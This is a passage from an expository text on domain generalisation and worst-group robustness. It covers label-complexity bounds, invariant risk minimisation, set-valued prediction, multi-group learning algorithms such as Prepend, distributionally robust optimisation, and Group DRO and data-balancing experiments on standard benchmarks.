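Each training domain eliminates the classifiers whose error on it exceeds a threshold β. The classifiers that survive on every training domain are all consistent with the evidence, and without further assumptions there is no reason to prefer one to another on a new domain. The learner must therefore do nearly as well as the worst survivor. With probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier h must satisfy

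err_T(h) ≤ max_f err_T(f) + ε

for every possible new domain T, where f ranges over the survivors.

If the training domains are varied enough that every survivor works at the rural hospital, h works there too. Otherwise the guarantee is weaker. In the previous section's age example, where every training patient is under 70 and healthy, a rule that flags everybody over 70 and a rule that flags nobody both survive. The guarantee therefore allows h to be wrong about every patient at a clinic where all patients are over 70. The developer can't detect this from the training data, because the maximum depends on labels at the clinic.

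Any survivor meets this goal, so the learner only has to find one. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu assume that some classifier has an error of at most α on every training domain, with α below β. This classifier need not be any good on the new domain. In the worst case over classes of VC dimension d, the number of labels needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² × k × d.

The first factor reflects how many labels it takes to tell an error rate of β from an error rate of α. It is 40 when α = 5% and β = 10%, so with d = 100 and k = 1,000 hospitals, the total is 4 million labels.

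Learning takes far fewer labels when only the k known domains matter, because the number then grows with d + k instead of d × k. Getting by with fewer labels relies on combining classifiers that each fail on a few domains, for example by majority vote. But a vote can be accurate on all k domains and still do worse than every survivor on a new one. If the class already contains all such votes and β is more than twice α, an accurate vote is itself a survivor, and the number of labels again grows with d + k.

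The hard case in the proof has one good classifier and many bad ones. The good one has an error of α on every training domain. Each bad one also has an error of α on all the training domains but one, where its error is slightly above β. On the new domain the good classifier is perfect and each bad one is wrong half the time, so the learner has to identify the good one. It can eliminate a bad classifier only with labels from the one domain where that classifier has the higher error, so it needs many labels from all k training domains.

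### Letting a few training domains fail

The cost falls sharply if survivors may fail on a small share γ of the training domains. It becomes, again up to logarithms,

β/(β − α)² × d/γ,

which no longer depends on k. With 1,000 hospitals and γ = 0.05, this is 80,000 labels instead of 4 million, a 50-fold saving.

The learner saves labels by visiting only some of the hospitals. It repeatedly picks one at random, draws a small batch of cases, and records which classifiers have an error on the batch above the midpoint between α and β. If a classifier fails at more than 5% of hospitals, then on average more than one visit in 20 is to a hospital where it fails. After enough visits, the learner returns the classifier that exceeded the midpoint on the fewest batches.

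No method can save much more than this. Suppose the 1,000 hospitals are copies of only 19 different ones, with at least 51 copies of each. A classifier that fails at one of the 19 then fails at 51 or more hospitals, more than the 50 allowed. The relaxed problem with 1,000 hospitals is therefore at least as hard as the strict problem with 19, so allowing 50 failures helps no more than cutting the number of hospitals by a factor of about 53.

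In exchange for needing fewer labels, the developer accepts a classifier that may fail at any 50 of the 1,000 hospitals. If the rural hospital resembles one of those 50, the guarantee may be of no use there. The relaxation makes sense if the developer suspects that some training hospitals are anomalous, or if new hospitals are random draws. For random draws, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that every surviving classifier fails on at most a share γ of all domains, plus a term that shrinks as the number of sampled domains grows. This result requires a slightly looser error target on new domains than on training domains. The number of sampled domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, but the total number of labels need not grow with the number of domains. Min-max ERM, by contrast, needs enough labels from each domain to estimate every classifier's error there.

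### Why a few target labels may not help

A developer might hope to avoid these costs by labelling a few patients at the new hospital. In the previous section's examples of failed adaptation, a single labelled patient was enough, because only two targets were possible. But Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that in the worst case a small labelled sample from the target reduces the number of training labels needed by no more than a constant factor. This remains true until the target sample reaches the order of

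(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

at which point the learner could do without the training domains altogether. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels. If the best classifier makes no errors on the target, the threshold is of order d/ε, or about 1,000.

This is because the number of labels needed from each training domain grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, which is about 2^100 in the hard case with d = 100. If the developer collects half as many target labels as it would take to learn from the target alone, these reduce the candidates to roughly 2^50, and finding the right one still takes about half as many training labels as before. By the same reasoning, 100 of the 10,000 target labels would save about 1% of the training labels.

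This statement concerns the hardest classes and domains. When the training data leave only a few plausible classifiers, as in the two-target examples, a handful of target labels can be enough to choose among them. Developers can also use target labels to test a finished classifier, which takes far fewer labels than learning one.

### Looking for features that hold everywhere

A learner could look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains, instead of assuming that some classifier works everywhere. Suppose half the patients at every hospital are ill. A shadow on the X-ray matches the diagnosis in 75% of cases at every hospital, while a mark left by the scanner matches it in 90% of cases at one training hospital and 80% at the other. If the learner had to rely on one of the two and looked only at the pooled data, it would choose the mark, which is right 85% of the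 time there. At a third hospital, the mark might be right only 10% of the time.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to avoid this. As Dwork, Hu and Shao describe it, IRM seeks a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. The shadow meets this condition because it indicates a 75% chance of illness at both hospitals, whereas the mark indicates a 90% chance at one and 80% at the other.

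The test works only if the mark's accuracy differs between the training hospitals. If the mark were right 85% of the time at both, it would pass too, and it would look better than the shadow. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. In their model, spurious measurements shift with the label by an amount that depends on the domain. If the shifts are the same in all the training domains, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

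Even when the shifts differ, there may be too few domains to rule out every spurious feature. Suppose that illness raises one spurious measurement by 1 unit at hospital A and 3 units at hospital B, and raises another by 3 units at A and 1 unit at B. Each measurement alone fails the invariance test, but their sum rises by 4 units at both hospitals, so it passes if the measurements are otherwise alike across the two hospitals. At a third hospital, illness might lower both measurements by 2 units, and a classifier that relied on the sum would then be wrong about most patients.

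Each additional training hospital can rule out one more spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues show that, apart from exceptional coincidences, the invariant features can be identified if the differences between domains cover every spurious direction. This takes at least one more domain than there are spurious directions, so 16 spurious directions need at least 17 domains. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

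Very flexible classifiers present another problem, which adding more hospitals doesn't solve. Such a classifier could rely on the shadow for images that resemble the training data and on the mark for all others, and a penalty computed from the training data would not detect this. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) gives counterexamples to IRM. Gouk and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that IRM is more fragile under real shifts than in simplified causal diagrams.

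Enforcing invariance can also make a classifier worse at its basic task. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, lists underfitting the training set as one way these methods fail. Consistent with this, *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that on most problems, dedicated methods lose less accuracy than ERM when they move to a new domain but still end up less accurate there. The paper's hypothesis is that their penalties raise the error on the training domains by more than they reduce the extra error on new ones.

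### When the features are identifiable but hard to find

Even if the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues prove this under an assumption about a simpler problem, in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few out of many measurements. They assume that exhaustive search can identify the combination from a polynomial number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. They draw separate data from this problem for each of two or more domains and add one spurious measurement whose relation to the label varies between domains. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found the invariant direction in these data would also find the hidden combination, contradicting the assumption.

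Similar hardness results start from the planted clique problem, which asks for a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Zhou and colleagues cite it as motivation, but don't claim that their assumption follows from it. In their proof, the one spurious measurement is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes from domain to domain. The hard part is finding the predictive combination, and that difficulty comes from the original problem used in the construction. The theorem therefore shows that a hard search can remain hard even with several domains, but not that removing spurious features is hard when the useful ones are easy to find.

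They also describe structures that make the search fast. For example, a program can check the features one at a time if each spurious feature's correlation with the label varies between domains and each invariant feature's correlation is stable. In simulations, increasing the differences between domains sixfold raised the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised it from 70% to 100%. For one version of their model, the number of examples needed from each domain is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between domains, so halving the separation quadruples the number. A developer whose hospitals are all alike would gain more from adding a different hospital than from collecting more scans at the same ones.

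Their tests on images are harder to interpret. On the bird photographs, with a strong link between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ERM, 74% for IRM and 79% for Group DRO. In the setting they call high diversity, these rose to 84%, 86% and 87%, but that setting also removed most of the shared bias towards the usual backgrounds, which would help any method. On coloured digits, IRM reached 61% worst-group accuracy against 54% for ERM, even when the training domains had the same relation between colour and label. Since differences between those domains cannot explain that gain, it may come from a regularising effect of the penalty.

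### Answering with a set of labels

A weaker guarantee is possible if the classifier may give more than one answer. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that return a set of labels, such as "pneumonia or healthy". The set counts as correct if it contains the true label. The goal is to reach a target recall for every label on as many domains as possible, while keeping the sets small. With a target of 90%, the set must include "pneumonia" for at least 90% of pneumonia patients and "healthy" for at least 90% of healthy ones.

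Predicting a set of labels avoids the conflicts that limit ordinary classifiers, because a set with both labels is right even when two hospitals label the same scan differently. But such a set doesn't help the doctor choose between the labels. A predictor that always returned every label would be useless, even though it would meet any recall target on every domain.

Generalising to new domains still requires assumptions. Tsibulsky and colleagues define a VC dimension over domains, where a predictor succeeds on a domain if it meets the recall target and fails otherwise. For linear predictors with two or more features, this dimension is infinite unless the domains are restricted. Success on any number of training domains then gives no uniform guarantee for new ones. The d log(1/α) limit is finite partly because it allows a margin between success and failure, which this definition does not,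 and it also becomes infinite as α goes to zero.

They recover a guarantee by assuming that the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with the same shape up to scale. If a linear predictor meets the target on every training domain, it then fails on at most a share γ of all domains, provided that the number of training domains is of order

L² (p + log(L/δ))/γ²,

where L is the number of labels and p the number of features. With two labels, ten features, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5,500 domains, ignoring constants.

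In practice the method can work with far fewer. Tsibulsky and colleagues trained neural networks on three image datasets from WILDS and tested them on new domains, with a target of 90% recall for every label. For each training domain, robust conformal prediction finds the score a label must reach to get 90% recall there. It includes a label in the predicted set if the label reaches the required score for at least one training domain. Their own method, SET-COVER, trains the network to keep the sets small, and puts more weight on a label in any training domain where its recall is below the target. The table gives the share of new domains that met the target, with the typical number of labels per set in brackets.

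| Task | Possible labels | One label (ERM) | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue scans, new patients | 2 | 63% (1.00) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Land use in satellite images, new regions and years | 3 | 8% (1.00) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Animals in camera images, new locations | 3 | 71% (1.00) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

On the satellite images, about one extra label for every ten images raised the share of domains that met the target from 8% to 72%. On the tissue scans, robust conformal prediction reached 93% mainly by returning both possible labels most of the time. SET-COVER usually returned a single label, but it missed the target for 29% of new patients.

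## Overlapping groups and groups nobody has named

Groups within a single population are easier to handle than unseen hospitals in one way, because a large random sample contains members of every group that isn't tiny. The number of groups makes them difficult. One patient can belong to hundreds of overlapping groups, and a classifier may fail on one that nobody thought to list.

### One predictor for many groups

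In multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, defined, the developer supplies a family of groups G and a hypothesis class H. The learner must find one predictor f such that

err_g(f) ≤ min_h err_g(h) + ε for every group g in G,

where h ranges over H. The excess error is therefore at most ε on every group, and each group has its own benchmark.

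If the groups were disjoint, the developer could train a separate classifier for each. But a 75-year-old smoker belongs to two groups, whose best classifiers may disagree about that patient. For ordinary error, the Bayes classifier is best on every group that can be identified from the input. For other measures of loss, there may be no classifier that is best on every such group.

Rothblum and Yona characterise the losses for which one predictor can satisfy every group, assuming that each person has a unique best prediction. Such a predictor exists for every family of groups and every class of predictors exactly when the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and label probability. This condition is needed because the family may contain the whole population as well as each person as a separate group. If the best predictor for the population differed from the best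 predictions for each person, no predictor could satisfy all the groups.

Error and squared error meet this condition, but the average of the false positive and false negative rates does not. Suppose some patients each have a 30% chance of being ill. Flagging them lowers this average in a group where 10% are ill, because with so few ill patients, each missed case adds a lot to the false negative rate. Flagging them raises the average in a group where 50% are ill. If these patients belong to both groups, no decision about them is best for both.

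### Why the predictor may have to leave the class

Even with ordinary error, the class may contain no solution. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two overlapping groups and a class containing only "always 1" and "always 0". A third of the population is in group 1 only, and half of these people have label 1. Another third is in both groups, and two thirds of them have label 1. The remaining third is in group 2 only, and none of them have label 1.

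| Predictor | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Always 0 | 58% | 33% |
| 1 in group 1, otherwise 0 | 42% | 17% |
| 0 in group 2, otherwise 1 | 58% | 33% |

Each of the two classifiers in the class is at least 16 points worse than the other on one of the groups. The predictor in the third row matches or beats both on each group, although it is not in the class. The predictor in the last row combines the same two classifiers but gives group 2 priority in the overlap, and it fails on group 1.

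The developer therefore needs a way to decide which group takes priority. In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu (2021) show that group sizes and each classifier's error on each group are not enough to decide this, so the learner also has to look at what happens where groups overlap. They construct two situations in which all these numbers are the same, yet any fixed order of priority leaves some group's error at least 12.5 points above its benchmark in one of them.

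### Patching one group at a time

Tosh and Hsu's algorithm, Prepend, builds the order one rule at a time. It starts with the classifier that has the lowest average error on the training data. In each round, it searches all pairs of a group and a classifier for the largest improvement over the current predictor on that group, after subtracting a tolerance. It then adds the rule "if the patient is in this group, use this classifier" to the front of the list. It stops when no classifier beats the current predictor on any group by more than the tolerance.

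Suppose there are 1,000 patients and three groups: those over 70, those who are vaccinated and those with weak immune systems. The class contains only "flag everyone" and "flag nobody", and the tolerance is five points.

| Patients | Number | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| In none of the groups | 300 | 30 |
| Over 70 only | 300 | 270 |
| Vaccinated only | 100 | 10 |
| Over 70 and vaccinated | 200 | 40 |
| Vaccinated with weak immunity | 100 | 60 |

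Prepend starts with "flag nobody", which is wrong about 41% of all patients. The next table shows how each patch changes the errors.

| Predictor | Over 70 | Vaccinated | Weak immunity | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 62% | 27.5% | 60% | 41% |
| Then flag the over-70s | 38% | 57.5% | 60% | 29% |
| Then stop flagging the vaccinated | 14% | 27.5% | 60% | 17% |
| Then flag those with weak immunity | 14% | 22.5% | 40% | 15% |
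| *Best single classifier for the group* | *38%* | *27.5%* | *40%* | *41%* |

The first patch helps patients over 70 but flags many healthy vaccinated ones. The second corrects this and also helps the over-70s, since most vaccinated patients in that group are well. After the third patch, every group's error is at or below its benchmark. The final list checks for weak immunity first, then vaccination, then age. If it checked age first, the predictor would misclassify 52.5% of vaccinated patients.

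The process ends even though a patch can undo part of an earlier one, because each patch changes the predictor only inside one group and lowers the error there by at least the tolerance ε. If every group makes up at least a share γ of the sample, each patch lowers the average error by at least γε. The number of patches is therefore at most the starting error divided by γε. In the example, this bound is 0.41/(0.1 × 0.05) = 82, but three patches were enough.

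### What a large family costs

The number of groups matters little for the amount of data. Tosh and Hsu give a second algorithm whose excess error on each group is of order

√(log(|G| × |H|)/n_g),

where |G| and |H| are the numbers of groups and classifiers and n_g is the number of examples from the group. Training on that group alone would give the same formula without |G|.

In the first section, ten yes-or-no attributes produced 59,049 groups. With 1,000 classifiers, the logarithm is about 18, compared with 7 for a single group. Covering all the groups therefore takes only about 2.6 times as many examples as covering one. Squaring the number of groups, to 3.5 billion, would add 11 to the logarithm.

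The size of the smallest group matters much more. For an excess error of 5 points, the formula requires about 7,200 examples from each group, ignoring constants. That takes a total sample of about 143,000 if the smallest group makes up 5% of the population, and 7.2 million if it makes up 0.1%. Developers usually set a minimum share and offer no guarantee for groups below it, which excludes many of the narrowest combinations of attributes.

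Prepend needs more data because its list may contain about 1/(γε) patches, and a longer list can fit more chance patterns in the sample. This raises the total number of examples from order log(|G| × |H|)/(γε²) to log(|G| × |H|)/(γ²ε³). At γ = ε = 5%, the increase is 400-fold, from 143,000 to 57 million.

The second algorithm avoids this drawback but is harder to use. It treats each pair of a group and a classifier as an expert that predicts only for members of its group. For each training example in turn, it chooses at random among the experts whose groups contain that example and adjusts their weights according to their losses. With 59,049 groups and 1,000 classifiers, it must maintain 59 million weights, and its final predictor is randomised.

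When any two groups are either disjoint or nested, as with countries, regions and towns, Deng and Hsu reach the faster rate with a simpler method, a fixed decision tree. In tests on twelve US census datasets, the tree was consistently at least as accurate as Prepend. Deng and Hsu also point out that a developer must be able to determine each person's groups both in training and in use, which privacy rules may prevent.

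Learning also requires fewer examples if every group has some classifier that is perfect on it. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which reduces 143,000 to about 7,200. Tosh and Hsu achieve this by training one classifier per group and letting the classifiers for a person's groups vote. The vote can fail when the classifiers are imperfect. In one of their examples, every such vote is more than 25 points above the benchmark on some group. Ardeshir and colleagues extend the faster rate to infinite families of finite VC dimension by fitting a predictor that agrees with some member of the class on each group, but they prove that finding such a predictor is NP-hard in general.

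### Finding the group that needs a patch

When the family of groups is infinite or too large to list, the learner needs a fast way to search for a group and a classifier together. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes a subroutine for this search and gives an algorithm that calls it a polynomial number of times. The algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the classifiers. Under mild conditions, no method can use substantially fewer examples, even with unlimited computing power.

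Here ε limits a group's excess error multiplied by γ, its share of the population. To keep excess error within 5 points on a group with a 5% share, the developer must set ε to 0.0025. With d_G = d_H = 10, the formula gives 3.2 million examples, because the requirement now grows with 1/γ² instead of 1/γ.

Okoroafor proves that the search itself can be NP-hard, even when finding the best group alone and finding the best classifier alone are each fast. The proof encodes maximum cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. The group assigns each point to a side, the objective makes the classifier match that assignment, and the score counts the links that cross. A learner might still avoid this search, but whether one can do so at the optimal rate is an open question.

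The search is unnecessary if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that a program can list. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a patient fits only 2^10 = 1,024 of the 59,049 descriptions, because a description that fits must, for each attribute, either ignore it or require the patient's own value. The groups' shares therefore sum to at most 1,024, so at most 20,480 groups can have a share of 5% or more. Okoroafor's method trains one classifier for each of these groups and combines them, so it needs only ordinary training. It also restores the dependence on 1/γ, which reduces the number of examples needed from 3.2 million to roughly 140,000.

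All these guarantees depend on the lists the developer chose. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wants to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or choose a class of classifiers that contains no good one for that group, and still meet the formal guarantee.

### Every subpopulation above a given size

A developer could try to avoid choosing by covering every subpopulation with at least a share α of the whole, whether or not it has a name. For right-or-wrong error, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, reduce the error of the worst one to a formula that involves only the average error:

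worst error = min(1, err/α).

As the first section showed, a group with share p has an error of at most err/p. A group with a share of at least α therefore has an error of at most err/α, or at most 1 if err/α exceeds 1. Some subpopulation reaches this limit. If err is below α, it consists of all the mistakes plus enough correctly classified cases to bring its share to α. If err is at least α, it contains only mistakes.

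When α = 5%, a classifier with 95% average accuracy has a worst error of 100%, so it has no guarantee for subpopulations of this size.

The formula also makes the criterion useless for choosing between fixed classifiers. When the average error is below α, the worst error is the average error multiplied by a constant, so ranking classifiers by either error gives the same order. Every classifier with an average error of α or more has a worst error of 100%.

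Suppose classifier A misclassifies 3% of patients in every language group, while classifier B misclassifies all speakers of one language, who make up 2% of patients, and nobody else. At α = 5%, the worst error is 60% for A and 40% for B, so B scores better on this criterion even though it fails one language group completely.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

The same problem affects a broader class of robust methods. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) study training against every distribution within a set distance of the training distribution, as measured by an f-divergence, one of a standard family of measures. The worst of these distributions puts more weight on the examples the classifier gets wrong, because the weight of each example can change separately. Hu and colleagues prove that minimising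 the worst-case error is equivalent to minimising the average error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

Training usually minimizes a smoother loss instead of the number of mistakes, but Hu and colleagues show that this does not remove the problem. With an unrestricted class of classifiers and full knowledge of the training distribution, one solution of robust training predicts exactly as the ordinary Bayes classifier does. With limited data, a limited class of classifiers and two labels, any solution that gradient-based robust training could settle on is also one that ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle on. A steeper loss puts more emphasis on badly misclassified examples, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. It can change the classifier, but nothing ensures that the change helps a real group.

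The formula does not apply to randomised classifiers, because their expected error on a single case can lie between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, where at least four are right on every case. Each classifier alone has a worst error of 100% at α = 10%. Choosing among the five at random lowers this to 20%, since no case has a higher chance of error. The average error is still 10%, so randomising spreads the mistakes out without reducing them. A majority vote would always be right in this example.

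The criterion is also more useful when losses vary in size, because large errors can reveal a neglected population, whereas a count of mistakes treats all errors alike. Duchi and Namkoong analyse how to estimate a single number for a mixture of populations, using squared error. If 90% of values are centred on 0 and 10% on 10, with equal noise, ordinary training gives an estimate of 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the robust estimate approaches 5, the minimax choice for the two populations, even though the learner never sees which population a value came from.

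### Restricting what counts as a group

Hu and colleagues conclude that the adversary has too much freedom. They propose that the developer sort the training examples into categories, and that the adversary be allowed to change only the proportions of those categories. This assumes that the developer has chosen the right categories and that the data within each stay the same. In a test on census records, with the two labels as categories, ordinary training had an average error of 15.3% and an error of 30.4% under the worst allowed reweighting of the categories. Unrestricted robust training gave almost the same figures, 15.4% and 30.4%. The restricted version had a higher average error, 18.7%, but its error under the worst reweighting was only 19.1%.

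A developer who can't name the groups may still be able to say what kind of information defines them. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) considers subpopulations defined by their inputs, and gives a training procedure that controls the worst loss over all those of a given size, α. Because only inputs define a subpopulation, it can't be selected by its labels. Suppose a random 5% of labels are wrong and a classifier's predictions match all the others. With α = 5%, its worst error is 100% if a subpopulation can consist of the mislabelled cases, but 5% if only inputs define it.

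The restriction assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in every subpopulation, so it does not protect a group whose members have the same inputs as everyone else but different labels. If the input fully determines the label, the restriction alone does not lower the worst error. The misclassified inputs are then a subpopulation defined by inputs, and the worst error is again min(1, err/α).

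The developer can narrow the definition further, to subpopulations defined by a few chosen attributes. For example, suppose a classifier's error is 2% for patients under 50 (half of all patients), 4% for those aged 50 to 70 (30% of patients), and 14% for those over 70 (20% of patients), and does not vary with age within these bands. Its average error is 5%. At α = 5%, the worst subpopulation defined by age has an error of 14%, instead of 100%. This number is more useful, but relying on it means assuming that failures vary with age. If the classifier failed on everyone who spoke a particular language, and those speakers were spread evenly over all ages, the number would not reveal the failure.

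*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits how complex the groups can be, rather than which attributes define them. It assumes that, among examples with the same label, a simple function of the features, such as one that detects a photograph's background, separates the groups. The adversary is a small neural network or a linear function, with a penalty on its complexity. It can give more weight to landbirds on water, but it can't single out randomly mislabelled photographs, because they have no simple feature in common. A tighter limit reduces the number of examples the learner needs to estimate the worst loss.

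The paper compares worst-group accuracy on the bird and celebrity photographs from earlier sections and on a set of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. Only Group DRO used group labels for the training examples.

| Training method | Birds | Celebrities | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| Every subpopulation of share α | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
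| Simple groups only | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Retraining with more weight on a first model's mistakes | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Named groups (Group DRO) | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

Unrestricted robust training improved on ERM here, so it does not always produce the ordinary classifier in practice. Restricting it to simple groups closed much of the remaining gap to Group DRO. Retraining on mistakes did equally well without that restriction, but fell behind when the experimenters added random label noise to the photographs, as expected from the argument about mislabelled examples.

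The bird and celebrity images fit the assumption because their groups are defined by the background and the person's gender, respectively. The satellite test used images from later years and measured accuracy in the worst region. Restricting the adversary to simple groups gave at most 32.3% on this test, compared with 32.4% for ERM. A rare and aggressive form of cancer that looks different in each patient might also be a group that no simple function identifies, in which case the method would give it no special protection.

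## Experiments that train for the worst of several known groups

The theorems so far give the number of examples a learner needs in the worst case. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether training for the worst group helps a particular neural network. Most of these experiments use the same few datasets, with four to sixteen groups named in advance.

### Four standard tests

The bird photographs from earlier sections form a dataset called Waterbirds. Like the other three standard datasets, it has a known spurious feature, and each of its groups combines one value of that feature with one label.

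| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no such mention |

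In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can do well on average by rarely calling a man blond. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. When the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", 76% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% otherwise. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Black or Muslim, are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Researchers divide these comments either into four groups, as in the table, or into sixteen overlapping ones, one for each combination of identity and label.

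Many methods need group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. These can be expensive to collect. For CivilComments, for example, someone has to read each comment and note every identity it mentions.

### How Group DRO trains

Group DRO adapts the repeated game from earlier sections to neural networks. Instead of fitting a new classifier in every round, the learner keeps one network and changes it slightly at each step:

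1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on the example, multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose this probability is about 90% in three groups and 14% in the fourth, so the losses are about 0.1 and 2. With equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the fourth group's weight rises from 25% to 69% after ten draws from each group, if the losses stay the same. Its examples then change the network far more than examples from the other groups do.

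In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ordinary training on three of the datasets. They first trained networks to convergence with each method, using standard settings. They then limited how closely the networks could fit the training data (regularisation), either by penalising large parameters up to 10,000 times as strongly as usual or by ending training after a few passes through the data (early stopping).

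| Dataset and setting | Average, ordinary | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
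| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, so the need for regularisation was less clear there. Group DRO and ordinary training both reached at least 99% accuracy on every group in the training data, and failed only on new examples.

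Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. Under the strong penalty, an ordinary network could no longer fit every bird photograph, and it classified only 36% of its worst group correctly even in training. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so errors on them add little to the average loss. Group DRO gave that group more weight, reached 97.5% accuracy on its worst group in training, and kept most of that accuracy on new images.

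Accuracy still falls more between training and testing for small groups. In the penalised Group DRO network, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group of bird photographs and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

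### Why reweighting can stop mattering

If a network's loss is zero on every training example, any weighted sum of those losses is also zero, so training it further with different loss weights will not change it.

The weights often don't affect which of many perfect fits the network reaches. For example, a linear model might have three coefficients, all starting at zero, and two training examples: input (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and input (0, 1, 1) with target −1. The coefficients (1, −1, 0) fit both examples, and so do (0, −2, 1). When the model trains on squared error, each step adds a multiple of one or both inputs to the coefficients, and the only perfect fit that such steps can reach is (1, −1, 0). Counting the first example 100 times as heavily changes the steps but not the final coefficients.

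Large networks tend to behave in the same way, even though they are not linear. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* that, without enough regularisation, reweighted training of a network with more parameters than it needs is likely to reach the same solution as ordinary training.

Discarding examples has a different effect, because the network no longer has to fit them. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, show this in a simulation with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. With ordinary training, the model used the spurious feature for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. After the researchers cut every group to the same size, the spurious feature no longer predicted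 the label, and the model learned the reliable one. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment, because worst-group accuracy on new data fell as training went on.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,000 synthetic bird photographs in unequal groups and got a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. Repeating images from the smaller groups until the groups were equal in size gave 36.6%, while discarding images from the larger groups gave roughly 80%. (The paper lists a mean over groups of 77.7% and a minimum of 83.7%, which are probably swapped.) Theory supports discarding in some settings, including the small-sample limits described earlier and the heavy-tailed data studied in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022).

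### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues compared Group DRO with four simple ways of balancing a dataset. A developer can balance the classes, which requires no group labels, or the groups, which requires a group label for every training example. In each case the developer can discard common examples or draw the rarer ones more often. Balancing the groups by discarding leaves only 224 of the 4,795 bird photographs, 56 in each of the four groups.

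The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data. It includes Just Train Twice, described below.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Classes balanced, discarding | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
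| Classes balanced, reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
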